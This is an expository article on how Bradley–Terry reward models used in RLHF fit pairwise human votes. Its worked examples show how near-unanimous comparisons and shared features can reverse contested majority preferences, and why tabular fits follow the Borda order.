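# How near-unanimous comparisons influence Bradley–Terry reward models

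## What a Bradley–Terry reward model fits

A reward model is a function that assigns a number to a language model's response, so that the responses people prefer get higher numbers. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, fit the reward model to those choices, and train the language model to write responses that score well. They collect choices instead of grades because most people find it much easier to pick the better of two responses than to grade a single response consistently.

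The Bradley–Terry model is the usual statistical model for turning choices into numbers. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 in work on chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it independently in 1952, and it was named after them. In RLHF, responses take the place of chess players, and each match is one person's vote.

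The model converts the share of voters who preferred one response into a difference between the two responses' scores, which grows without limit as the share approaches one. Most reward models compute every score from the same parameters, so a few near-unanimous comparisons could shift those parameters enough to put a pair on which people split 55 to 45 in the wrong order. Whether this happens depends on how the fitting procedure trades off errors across comparisons.

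### From votes to reward gaps

Take two responses, $a$ and $b$, and let some number of people vote between them. The win rate of $a$ over $b$ is the share of the votes that go to $a$. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a score $r$ and predicts the win rate from the difference:

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with $\sigma(0) = 1/2$. The formula depends only on the reward gap $r_a - r_b$, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. The model predicts a win rate $p$ exactly when the gap equals $\ln(p/(1-p))$, the log-odds of $p$.

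| Win rate | Odds | Log-odds (reward gap needed) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.22 to 1 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 6.91 |

The same change in win rate requires a larger change in the reward gap as the win rate nears zero or one. Going from 55% to 60% adds 0.20 to the gap, while going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. A lopsided comparison, meaning one with a win rate close to zero or one, therefore needs a much wider gap than a contested one. The gap at 99% is 23 times as wide as the gap at 55%.

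Log-odds also add up along a chain of comparisons. If $a$ beats $b$ with 90% of the votes and $b$ beats $c$ with 90%, the model has to put $a$ at 2 × 2.197 = 4.39 above $c$, which predicts a win rate of 98.8%. The actual votes between $a$ and $c$ may not match that prediction, and much of the difficulty in fitting comes from such mismatches.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give assumptions under which the Bradley–Terry formula follows. Each response has a fixed value, each annotator judges it with a private bias, and the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution across annotators. Under these assumptions, a win rate of 55% means that the two responses are nearly equal in value. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, objects that an even split can also arise when one response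 is much better but the difference takes effort to notice, as with a fluent answer that misleads in one detail. If so, getting the order of some contested pairs wrong may be a serious error.

To fit the scores, one chooses those that make the recorded votes most probable. With $n_{ab}$ votes on a pair and an observed win rate $p_{ab}$, the log-likelihood is

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} n_{ab}\Big[\,p_{ab}\ln\sigma(r_a-r_b) + (1-p_{ab})\ln\sigma(r_b-r_a)\Big]$$

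Training minimises the negative of this sum, so each vote adds a loss of $\ln(1+e^{-g})$, where $g$ is the gap in favour of the response the voter chose.

When the vote on a pair is unanimous, the loss per vote is 0.69 at a gap of zero, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. It keeps falling as the gap grows and never reaches zero, so no finite gap minimizes it. Bong and Rinaldo (2021) note in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that a response that wins every comparison against all the others gets an infinite score. Votes on other pairs can keep the gap finite, though. L. R. Ford's 1957 condition for this, which Hamilton and colleagues quote, is that for every split of the responses into two groups, each group has a response that won at least one vote against a response in the other.

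### Free scores and shared features

The simplest Bradley–Terry model is a tabular reward, in which each response has its own score that can change without affecting the others. This suits a contest with few players and many matches. Sun and colleagues give the example of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of different language models. It had collected more than 1.7 million votes on 130 models, an average of over 26,000 matches per model.

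Reward modelling has the opposite shape. A response typically appears in a single comparison, so $N$ responses come with only $N/2$ comparisons, and a table of free scores would have nothing to offer for a response that nobody has voted on. Developers therefore compute the score from features of the response. In a linear reward,

$$r(a) = \theta \cdot x_a$$

where $x_a$ is a list of numbers describing the response and $\theta$ is a list of weights, one per feature, which training has to find. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, defend this as a picture of real reward models on the ground that a network which first turns text into an embedding (a long vector of numbers) and then combines the entries linearly is exactly this, provided the embedding stays fixed. Many developers put a small neural network on top of the embedding instead, so the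 linear case is a simplification. It does allow a reader to check everything by hand.

When the reward is linear in a response's features, the reward gap is $\theta \cdot (x_a - x_b)$, and fitting the model is logistic regression on the feature differences $x_a - x_b$. Each feature has one weight, which affects the reward gap of every pair whose responses differ in that feature. If length is a feature, a vote between a long and a short cooking recipe can change the predicted preference between a long and a short legal summary. A tabular reward is the special case in which each response has one feature that no other response shares.

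### The condition at the optimum

At the best fit the derivative of the log-likelihood is zero. Write $g$ for the gap on one pair. Since the derivative of $\ln\sigma(t)$ is $1-\sigma(t)$, the derivative of the pair's term with respect to $g$ is

$$n\big[\,p\,(1-\sigma(g)) - (1-p)\,\sigma(g)\big] = n\,\big[\,p-\sigma(g)\big]$$

The bracket on the right is the residual, the observed win rate minus the predicted one. The gap changes with the weights at the rate $x_a - x_b$, so the chain rule multiplies by the feature difference. Summing over pairs and setting the total to zero gives

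$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} n_{ab}\,\big(p_{ab}-\sigma(r_a-r_b)\big)\,(x_a-x_b) = 0$$

Each term is one comparison's pull on the weights, which equals its number of votes times its residual times its feature difference. The log-likelihood is concave, so any weights that satisfy the equation are a best fit.

This condition requires the residuals, weighted by votes and feature differences, to sum to zero for each feature. Individual residuals can be nonzero, so the model can permanently underpredict a 99% pair as long as it overpredicts some other pairs that involve the same feature. A residual also can never exceed one in size, while log-odds are unbounded. When all scores are equal, 100 votes at 99% exert a pull of 49 times the feature difference, and 100 votes at 55% exert a pull of 5 times the feature difference. The ratio is about ten, well below the ratio of 23 between the required gaps. The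 pull of the 99% pair weakens as its gap widens and reaches zero at a gap of 4.60.

For a tabular reward, the condition is that the model expects each response to win as many votes as it actually won. Suppose 100 people vote on each pair among A, B and C. A beats B unanimously, A beats C by 90 to 10, and B and C tie at 50 each. The best fit puts A 3.04 above B and 2.86 above C, which leaves C 0.18 above B. The gap between A and B is finite despite the unanimous vote because C won some votes against A and B won some against C.

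| Response | Votes won | Votes the model expects |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 + 90 = 190 | 95.4 + 94.6 = 190 |
| B | 0 + 50 = 50 | 4.6 + 45.4 = 50 |
| C | 10 + 50 = 60 | 5.4 + 54.6 = 60 |

Every total is right and every single pair is off by 4.6 votes. The model has turned an exact tie between B and C into a slight preference for C, because C did better than B against A. (With equal votes on every pair, a tabular fit always orders responses by their Borda scores, the sum of each response's win rates against all the others.)

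### When no scores match every win rate

In that example the fit spread its errors evenly. In general the errors go wherever they cost the least, and Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, state the cost exactly. Their Theorem 5.2 splits the Bradley–Terry loss into a constant, which no choice of scores can change, and an average over pairs of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and the predicted win rate. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. For an observed win rate $p$ and a prediction $q$ the divergence is

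$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

which is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise. The constant reflects disagreement among the voters themselves.

Predicting a tie on a 55% pair adds 0.005 per vote to the loss, compared with predicting 55%. Predicting a tie on a 99% pair adds 0.637, about 127 times as much. Predicting 45% on the 55% pair, which ranks the wrong response higher, adds 0.020, while predicting 95% on the 99% pair adds 0.025. So with equal votes, a fit that must either reverse the 55% pair or predict 95% on the 99% pair will reverse the 55% pair.

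Xing shows that when all the log-odds are small, the misfit is about one-eighth of the squared error in log-odds. The reversed 55% pair follows this rule (0.40² / 8 = 0.020). When the 99% pair is fitted at 95%, its gap is 1.65 too narrow, and the rule would give a misfit of 0.34, more than ten times the actual value. Far from a tie, even a large shortfall in the gap adds little misfit. A lopsided pair still needs a wide gap to fit well, but widening the gap the rest of the way to 4.60 improves the fit only slightly.

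If some set of scores reproduces every win rate, the average divergence can reach zero, and Pukdee and colleagues prove that any best fit then recovers every win rate in the data. A 99% pair gets a score gap of 4.60 and a 55% pair gets a gap of 0.20, and fitting one does not distort the other. In a test on synthetic data with 16 items, they also altered the win rates so that no set of scores could match them all, without changing the best-fitting scores. With 131,072 comparisons, the trained network came close to those scores in both versions, but its average error on win rates was 2.8 percentage points on the matchable data and 6.6 on the altered data.

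So lopsided comparisons can do damage only where the model cannot fit every comparison, which happens in two ways. The first is that no set of scores matches all the win rates. According to Xing, a tabular reward, which gives each response its own score, can match them exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of compared responses. If A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time, the sum is 0.41 + 0.41 − 2.20 = −1.39, so no scores fit these win rates. On Chatbot Arena votes covering 32 language models and 74 pairs, Xing found more inconsistency than chance would produce (p = 0.008), but the best scores lost only 0.0034 bits per vote, and some of that loss was sampling noise.

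The other way is a shortage of features, which can cause much larger losses. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the smallest case, in which three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them in increasing order of the feature and a negative weight in decreasing order, so a linear reward can produce only two of the six possible rankings, and the middle response can never come first. The gap between 0 and 1 also equals the gap between 1 and 2, whatever the weight, so if one pair has a win rate of 99% and the other 55%, the model will get at least one of them wrong. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) point out in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that with two features and three responses that do not lie on a line, a linear reward can produce any gaps that free scores could.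 But in practice responses vastly outnumber features, and Nasipuri and colleagues note that with more than $d+1$ responses for $d$ features, a linear reward cannot produce most rankings.

### Two standards for the learned order

Misjudging the size of a reward gap may do little harm, but it is harder to excuse a reversal, where the learned reward orders a pair against the majority of its voters. Researchers borrow requirements, called axioms, from social choice theory, the study of voting rules, to specify which reversals a method must avoid.

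Pareto optimality requires the learned ranking to keep every unanimous preference. If all 100 voters prefer a correct proof to the same proof with a missing step, the correct proof must score higher.

Pairwise majority consistency requires a method to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists. If A beats B in 55% of comparisons, B beats C in 60% and A beats C in 70%, the scores must put A first, B second and C last. When the majorities form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), no such ranking exists and the axiom does not apply. Ge and colleagues also exempt a linear reward when no choice of weights could produce the ranking, but Hollender and Kraiczy do not.

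Pairwise majority consistency depends only on which response wins each pair, so a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% majority. The two affect the likelihood very differently, and even a tabular Bradley–Terry fit can violate this axiom. A tabular fit does satisfy Pareto optimality when every pair has votes, but Ge and colleagues proved that a fit with linear features can violate both axioms. Pareto optimality constrains only unanimous pairs, and Hollender and Kraiczy remark that full agreement becomes unlikely with many human raters. They apply the axiom mainly to training in which the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. There, a violation means that the reward model scores a response above one that is better on every principle.

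## One shared feature: a 99% comparison against several contested ones

Even a linear reward with one feature can be forced to reverse a majority preference. Suppose the feature is length, and every pair compares two answers that differ by 200 words. On one prompt, the shorter answer stops before the solution, and 99 of 100 voters choose the longer one. On each of $m$ other prompts, both answers are complete, and 55 of 100 voters choose the shorter one. If we measure length in units of 200 words, the longer answer's reward minus the shorter answer's is the weight $w$ for every pair. A positive weight reverses the majority preference on all the contested pairs and a negative weight reverses it on the lopsided one, so no weight matches the majority on every pair.

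All pairs have the same number of votes and the same feature difference. Both cancel from the condition at the optimum, which leaves only the residuals:

$$(0.99-\sigma(w)) + m\,(0.45-\sigma(w)) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sigma(w)=\frac{0.99+0.45m}{m+1}$$

The fraction on the right is the share of all votes, pooled over the pairs, that went to the longer answer.

| Contested pairs | Votes for the longer answer | Predicted win rate | Weight $w$ |
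|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 of 200 | 72.0% | 0.94 |
| 2 | 189 of 300 | 63.0% | 0.53 |
| 5 | 324 of 600 | 54.0% | 0.16 |
| 9 | 504 of 1,000 | 50.4% | 0.016 |
| 10 | 549 of 1,100 | 49.9% | −0.004 |
| 20 | 999 of 2,100 | 47.6% | −0.10 |

With nine contested pairs, the fit still favours length, so the model matches the majority on the 99% pair but goes against it on all nine contested pairs. With a tenth, the fit favours the shorter answer, and the model scores the truncated answer in the 99% pair above the complete one. Near this switch, the model has only a slight preference either way. At $m=9$ it predicts 50.4% on the 99% pair, and the residual of 0.486 on that pair balances the nine residuals of −0.054 on the contested pairs.

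### Majorities, log-odds and the likelihood

Two simpler rules give a sense of how much influence nine pairs is. The first counts majorities, so each pair contributes one point to the direction its majority favors. The lopsided pair then ties with one contested pair and loses to two. The second averages the reward gaps that the pairs require, which gives $w = (4.60 - 0.20m)/(m+1)$. This average stays positive until $m$ reaches 23, so the lopsided pair outweighs up to 22 contested ones.

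The likelihood falls between the two because a pair's pull is bounded, while the gap needed to fit that pair can be arbitrarily large. When the weight is zero, the pull per vote is $p - 1/2$ times the feature difference. The next table shows how many 55% pairs balance one opposing pair under each rule.

| Win rate of the opposing pair | Majorities | Likelihood | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
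| 60% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| 99% | 1 | 9.8 | 22.9 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 9.98 | 34.4 |
| 100% | 1 | 10 | no limit |

In the 60% row, the likelihood and the average of log-odds agree. Xing proves that this holds generally when all the log-odds are small. The Bradley–Terry fit is then the least-squares fit to the log-odds, with each pair weighted by how often it appears, up to a third-order error. Close to a tie, log-odds are almost exactly $4(p - 1/2)$, so residuals and required gaps are nearly proportional. Beyond about 90%, the required gap grows much faster than the residual. Moving a comparison from 90% to unanimity makes its required gap infinite but raises the number of 55% pairs that balance it only from eight to ten.

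A 99% pair has only slightly more influence on the sign of the weight than a 90% pair. The number of opposing pairs it can outweigh depends much more on how contested those pairs are. If they split 51 to 49, a 99% pair outweighs 48 of them and balances 49.

### Net votes decide the sign

In the example the sign of the weight follows the majority of the pooled votes. A more general rule covers unequal votes, unequal feature differences and other losses. Let $\ell(t)$ be the loss from one vote when the reward gap against that voter's choice is $t$. For Bradley–Terry this is $\ln(1+e^t)$, whose slope at zero is one half. With $n_i$ votes, win rate $p_i$ and feature difference $d_i$ on pair $i$, the total loss is

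$$L(w) = \sum_i n_i\big[\,p_i\,\ell(-w d_i) + (1-p_i)\,\ell(w d_i)\big]$$

and its slope at $w=0$ is

$$L'(0) = -\,\ell'(0)\sum_i n_i(2p_i-1)\,d_i$$

The quantity $n_i(2p_i-1)$ is the pair's net votes, the votes for its first response minus the votes for its second. If the sum of net votes times feature differences is positive and $\ell$ has a positive slope at zero, the loss falls as $w$ rises from zero. Because the loss is convex, its minimum must then be at a positive $w$. The fitted weight therefore has the same sign as the sum for any such convex loss.

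With 100 votes per pair, the 99% pair contributes +98 and each contested pair contributes −10, so the weight changes sign between nine and ten contested pairs. The size of the weight does depend on the loss. With nine contested pairs, the weight is positive under all three losses, at 0.016 for Bradley–Terry, 0.008 for the exponential loss $e^t$, and 1 for the hinge loss $\max(0, 1+t)$.

A related result in *An Analysis of Loss Functions for Binary Classification and Regression* (2023) helps explain why the choice of loss doesn't matter here. For the standard family of consistent losses, the derivative is the log-likelihood's derivative times a weight that depends on the size of the gap but not its sign. When $w=0$, every gap is zero, so every comparison gets the same weight.

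The rule does not use log-odds. If the 99% pair has 100 votes and a single contested pair has 1,000, the contested pair determines the sign of the weight, by 100 net votes to 98. A small feature difference can also let a contested pair outweigh the 99% pair. Suppose the broken-off answer lacks only its last 20 words, a tenth of the usual difference in length, and 99% of voters still prefer the complete one. Its pull per vote at zero is now 0.049, against 0.050 for one contested pair with the full difference. The weight comes out at about −0.004, so the model slightly favors the broken-off answer. Even a unanimous preference between near-duplicate responses can be outweighed this way. An average of log-odds, fitted by least squares, would have given a positive weight of 0.26, because a lopsided pair with a small feature difference needs a very large weight.

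The rule is weaker with several features. Let $v$ be the sum of each pair's feature-difference vector times its net votes. Convexity guarantees only that the fitted weights satisfy $\theta \cdot v \ge 0$, so an individual weight can have the opposite sign to its entry in $v$. The sizes of the reward gaps also begin to matter, because fitting a lopsided pair may require a wide gap that several weights produce together.

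Adding features can also remove the conflict. If a second feature records whether an answer is complete, weights of −0.20 on length and 4.80 on completeness fit every pair exactly, for any $m$. Real reward models have plenty of room for such a feature. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list embeddings ranging from 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 in GPT-3. But some direction in the embedding must separate broken-off answers from merely short ones, and the data must contain enough comparisons to find it.

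### Log loss as a weighting of probabilities

The Bradley–Terry loss, which statisticians call log loss, has a reputation for giving too much weight to extreme probabilities. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) make this precise in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*. For any cutoff $c$, a model can predict whether more than a share $c$ of voters prefer the longer answer. The penalty is $c$ for a wrong yes and $1-c$ for a wrong no. Every proper scoring rule, meaning a loss that is lowest on average when the prediction equals the true probability, is a mixture of these penalties over all cutoffs, with a weight function $\omega(c)$ that sets how much each cutoff counts.

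Squared error on the predicted probability gives every cutoff the same weight. Log loss gives cutoff $c$ the weight $\omega(c) = 1/(c(1-c))$, which is 4 at one half and 101 at 0.99. Buja and colleagues infer from this "a heavy reliance on extreme probability estimates". For example, predicting 98% on a 99% pair adds 0.0031 per vote to the loss, while predicting 54% on a 55% pair adds 0.0002. But only the cutoff at one half matters for ordering two responses.

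The model reverses the nine contested pairs because their net votes add up to only 90, while the lopsided pair has 98 in the other direction. The loss's weight function cannot explain the reversals. With equal feature differences, the model predicts the same win rate on all ten pairs, and any proper scoring rule with a unique minimum is lowest when that rate equals the pooled share of votes, 50.4%. Squared error gives the same answer, although its weight function treats a 55% question and a 99% question alike.

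Training also adjusts gaps, and on that scale the extra weight disappears. For a general proper scoring rule, one vote's pull is

$$(p-q)\;\omega(q)\;q'\;d$$

where $q$ is the predicted win rate and $q'$ is the rate at which $q$ rises with the gap. The logistic function has $q' = q(1-q)$, the exact reciprocal of log loss's weight function, so the two multiply to one and leave the residual. Buja and colleagues call such a loss and link function a canonical pair, and they prove that for any canonical pair the slope of the loss never exceeds one. Exponential loss, which boosting algorithms use, does not form a canonical pair with its own link. A vote against a gap of 4.60 has a pull of 99 under exponential loss and 0.99 under log loss.

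In other situations, the way a loss weights probabilities does change the fit. Buja and colleagues rebuild an example by Hand and Vinciotti in which the true probability rises over a square like a spiral staircase. The boundary at each cutoff is a straight line, but the lines are not parallel, so no linear model fits them all. Logistic regression on 4,000 simulated points put its 0.3 boundary roughly parallel to the true 0.5 boundary and well away from the true 0.3 boundary. A loss that concentrated its weight near 0.3 produced a boundary close to the true one.

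The example is only partly discouraging for reward models, because the log-loss fit ran roughly parallel to the 0.5 boundary, which is the one that orders responses. But the example's layout is symmetric, and preference data may not be. Buja and colleagues got smaller gains on real medical records. They tuned a loss for high probabilities of diabetes, and it clearly beat logistic regression only at 0.95, the most extreme of four cutoffs, and did slightly worse at 0.5. Moving weight towards one half also reduces stability. Even squared error is not convex once the logistic function turns gaps into probabilities, and without convexity the slope at zero determines only the direction in which training first moves.

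### Three measures of a comparison's weight

Whether the likelihood overweights lopsided comparisons depends on how weight is defined. For a pair with win rate $p$, weight could mean any of three properties of the curve of average loss per vote against the reward gap: the slope at zero gap, the drop from there to the minimum, or the curvature at the minimum.

| Measure, per vote | 55% pair | 99% pair | Ratio |
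|---|---|---|---|
| Pull at zero gap, $p-1/2$ | 0.05 | 0.49 | 9.8 |
| Loss if the gap stays at zero | 0.005 | 0.637 | 127 |
| Curvature once fitted, $p(1-p)$ | 0.2475 | 0.0099 | 0.04 |

The loss on the 99% pair falls steeply and far as the gap widens, then nearly flattens around its minimum. The pair pulls hardest at the start of training, when all gaps are near zero. If the model can widen the gap, the pull drops to 0.04 by the time the prediction reaches 95%, which is less than a contested pair exerts at zero. If the features prevent the gap from widening, as in the length example, the pull stays near 0.49 throughout training. This second figure matters when the model cannot fit every pair and must leave one unfitted.

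The third measure applies when the model can match every win rate and the only errors come from having too few votes. Fisher information measures how tightly data pin down a parameter, and in large samples the variance of the estimate is its inverse. In *Reviving The Classics* (2025), Shen, Sun and Ton write it out for a linear Bradley–Terry model:

$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i n_i\,p_i(1-p_i)\,(x_{a_i}-x_{b_i})(x_{a_i}-x_{b_i})^\top$$

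Each vote counts in proportion to $p(1-p)$ times the square of its feature difference. A lopsided pair has been compared to a chess match between a world champion and a newcomer, which gives little information about either player's ability.

Suppose a developer wants to estimate the weight on politeness. Two correct proofs that differ only in politeness split voters 55 to 45, while a polite correct proof gets 99% of votes against a curt wrong one. Even if the developer already knows the weight on correctness, a vote on the 99% pair gives one twenty-fifth as much information about politeness as a vote on the 55–45 pair. Estimating the politeness weight with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 votes on the first pair or about 10,100 on the second.

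Sun and colleagues also conclude that comparisons should be between responses fairly close in reward. They base this on a bound on the error in a reward gap, which has $p(1-p)$ in the denominator, where $p$ lies between the true and fitted win rates. If the fitted win rate is half a percentage point too low, the gap is 0.02 too narrow when the true win rate is 55% and 0.41 too narrow when it is 99%.

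For a fixed feature difference, lopsided pairs give little information about the weight. But in a correct one-feature model, a 99% pair must have a feature difference 23 times as large as a 55% pair's. The information from a vote is proportional to $p(1-p)$ times the square of that difference, so a vote on the 99% pair gives 21 times as much information about the shared weight. Information per vote peaks at about 92%, where it is 44 times that of a 55% pair. Beyond that point, the fall in $p(1-p)$ outweighs the growth in the squared difference, but the decline is slow, and a vote on a 99.9% pair still gives nearly five times as much information as one on a 55% pair.

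Experiments by Shen and colleagues are consistent with this. The experiments compared eight ways of choosing which pairs to label, using two Anthropic datasets of helpful and harmless responses and three open language models. Choosing pairs by Fisher information, computed from the last layer of the reward model, gave better rankings of 500 responses per prompt than choosing the pairs with the largest predicted gaps or those with predictions closest to 50%. Existing reward models supplied the labels in place of people, so the tests provide little evidence about human voters who contradict the model.

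Estimating a gap precisely is also different from being certain of its sign. After 100 votes, the standard error of the gap is about 0.20 at 55% and 1.0 at 99%. The contested pair's gap is therefore estimated five times as precisely but is only one standard error from zero, while the lopsided pair's gap is 4.6 standard errors from zero. Pukdee and colleagues use this in their accuracy bound, since an estimate keeps the right order whenever its error is smaller than the true gap. One vote is enough to identify the better response in a 99% pair with at most a 5% chance of error. For a 55% pair, a lower bound from Xing shows that any test needs at least 81 votes, and following the simple majority takes about 270.

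Xing's other result weakens the case for treating contested pairs as the informative ones. If voters notice only part of the difference between two responses, a vote's information about the true difference scales with the square of the share they notice, so voters who notice half of it supply at most a quarter of the information.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that the influence of lopsided pairs is justified. Flipping one verdict changes the log-likelihood by exactly the reward gap, which is 4.60 for a 99% pair and 0.20 for a 55% pair. They simulated judges that all agreed with human choices 60% of the time but differed in which pairs they got wrong. The recovered ranking got much worse as the errors moved to pairs that were far apart. They then had six language models compare texts from two collections, 200 school reading passages and 200 student essays.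 The more often a model kept its verdict on far-apart pairs when the two texts swapped places, the better its ranking matched the human one, with a correlation of 0.90. On close pairs the correlation was 0.25, indistinguishable from zero with twelve data points. One model, Gemma-3-4B, kept its verdict on only 9% of the closest reading passages and still ranked the passages about as well as GPT-5.4-nano, which kept 72%.

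The argument is sound for the task it was made for, where each text has its own score and the aim is to recover one overall ranking. In that task, an error between distant texts moves a score a long way, and votes on close pairs are noisy anyway. The argument does not apply to the length example. The 99% vote there is perfectly reliable, but it reflects whether an answer is complete. Length is the model's only feature, so fitting that vote changes the order of the answers on nine prompts where voters were choosing between complete answers.

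## Three responses and 100 voters: the majority's favourite comes second

In the length example, a single shared feature forced the reversals, and a second feature would have removed them. A reversal can also happen when every response has its own free score, even with only three responses to one prompt. Suppose 100 people rank responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ as follows.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
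|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | b | a | c |
| 5 | a | b | c |
| 40 | a | c | b |
| 1 | b | c | a |

Each ranking contains a vote on all three pairs. Response $b$ beats $a$ by 55 to 45 and beats $c$ by 60 to 40, while $a$ beats $c$ by 99 to 1. These majorities form the order $b$, $a$, $c$, so pairwise majority consistency requires a method to return it. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines two more axioms that require $b$ to come first here. Majority consistency applies because more than half of the voters, 55 of 100, rank $b$ first. Condorcet consistency applies because $b$ beats each of the other responses in a head-to-head vote. The tabular Bradley–Terry fit violates all three axioms on this profile.

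### The fitted scores

Set the score of $c$ to zero. Matching the expected votes to the actual ones and dividing by 100 gives one equation per response:

$$\sigma(r_a-r_b)+\sigma(r_a)=0.45+0.99=1.44$$
$$\sigma(r_b-r_a)+\sigma(r_b)=0.55+0.60=1.15$$
$$\sigma(-r_a)+\sigma(-r_b)=0.01+0.40=0.41$$

The solution is $r_a = 1.59$ and $r_b = 1.15$. The model ranks $a$ first and predicts that $b$ beats $a$ only 39% of the time.

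| Pair | Win rate | Reward gap | Predicted win rate | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b over a | 55% | −0.44 | 39.1% | +0.159 |
| b over c | 60% | 1.15 | 75.9% | −0.159 |
| a over c | 99% | 1.59 | 83.1% | +0.159 |

A reader can check the fit by adding the predictions for each response and comparing the total with the sum of its observed vote shares. The predictions for $a$ sum to 60.9% + 83.1% = 144%, and those for $b$ sum to 39.1% + 75.9% = 115%. The three residuals have the same size because each response appears in two pairs and its two errors must cancel.

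The win rates of 55% for $b$ over $a$ and 99% for $a$ over $c$ would put $b$ 0.20 + 4.60 = 4.80 above $c$, but the 60% win rate of $b$ over $c$ corresponds to a gap of only 0.41. No set of scores matches all three win rates, and the maximum-likelihood fit puts $a$ above $b$. Compared with the best fit that ties $a$ and $b$, it loses 0.047 of log-likelihood per vote on the pair $b$–$a$, but this is outweighed by gains of 0.042 per vote on $a$–$c$ and 0.037 on $b$–$c$.

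A million voters in the same proportions would produce the same scores, because multiplying every count by the same number does not move the optimum. The misfit also does not look like sampling noise. If the 300 votes had come from 300 different people, the usual test statistic (twice the difference in log-likelihood between the fitted model and one that predicts every win rate exactly) would be 52, whereas noise alone would give about 1.

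Better features do not help either, because the model can already give each of the three responses any score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts, one caused by too few features and the other by win rates that no set of scores can match. Richer features shrink the first part but can enlarge the second, because they let the model distinguish more responses whose win rates conflict. In the paper's tests on three real preference datasets, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. In the 100-voter profile, the first part is zero, so all of the avoidable loss, an average of 0.086 per vote, comes from the second.

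### Why the fit follows the Borda order

The three responses have Borda scores of 1.44, 1.15 and 0.41, and the fitted scores rank them in the same order. A short proof shows why a tabular fit always follows the Borda order when every pair has the same number of votes.

Let $B_k$ be the Borda score of response $k$ and $p_{kj}$ its win rate over response $j$. With $n$ votes on each pair, the condition at the optimum for the score $r_k$ is

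$$n\sum_{j\neq k}\big(p_{kj}-\sigma(r_k-r_j)\big)=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad B_k=\sum_{j\neq k}\sigma(r_k-r_j)$$

The right-hand sum leaves out the response itself. Since $\sigma(r_k-r_k)=1/2$, adding one half to both sides puts that term back:

$$B_k+\tfrac12=\sum_{\text{all } j}\sigma(r_k-r_j)=S(r_k),\qquad S(t)=\sum_{\text{all } j}\sigma(t-r_j)$$

The function $S$ is the same for every response, and it is strictly increasing because each of its terms is. So $r_k > r_l$ exactly when $B_k > B_l$. In the example, $S$ takes the values 1.94, 1.65 and 0.91 at the scores of $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 0.5 more than that response's Borda score.

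The first step requires every pair to have the same number of votes, so that $n$ cancels. Otherwise, each response would have its own weighted version of $S$, and we could not compare the responses using a single $S$.

Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, studied the link between Borda's voting rule and Zermelo's version of the Bradley–Terry fit. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the equivalence for reward models, assuming unlimited data and comparisons drawn uniformly from all pairs. They add a small penalty on squared scores so that a best fit exists even when one response wins every vote. The penalty adds a multiple of $t$ to $S(t)$, which is still increasing, so the same proof works.

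Xiao and colleagues prove a slightly more general version. They subtract one response's condition from another's and find that the difference in Borda scores equals $e^{r_k}-e^{r_l}$ times a positive sum. Their lemma allows any labels, as long as the two weights on a pair add up to the same total for every pair. For example, if each pair were labelled only with its majority's verdict, $b$ would score 2, $a$ would score 1 and $c$ would score 0, so $b$ would come first.

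Half of the argument holds for any strictly increasing function from reward gaps to win rates, not only the logistic function. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) notes that, under any such function, the scores have the same order as the summed *predicted* win rates. The other half, that these sums match the observed ones, is specific to the Bradley–Terry likelihood.

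### When $a$ overtakes $b$

If only the votes between $a$ and $c$ change, $b$ keeps a Borda score of 1.15. The score of $a$ is 0.45 plus its win rate over $c$, so $a$ overtakes $b$ once that win rate passes 70%.

| Win rate of a over c | Log-odds | Borda score of a | Predicted win rate of b over a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.05 | 53.4% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1.15 | 50.0% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.25 | 46.5% |
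| 90% | 2.20 | 1.35 | 42.7% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.44 | 39.1% |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 1.45 | 38.7% |

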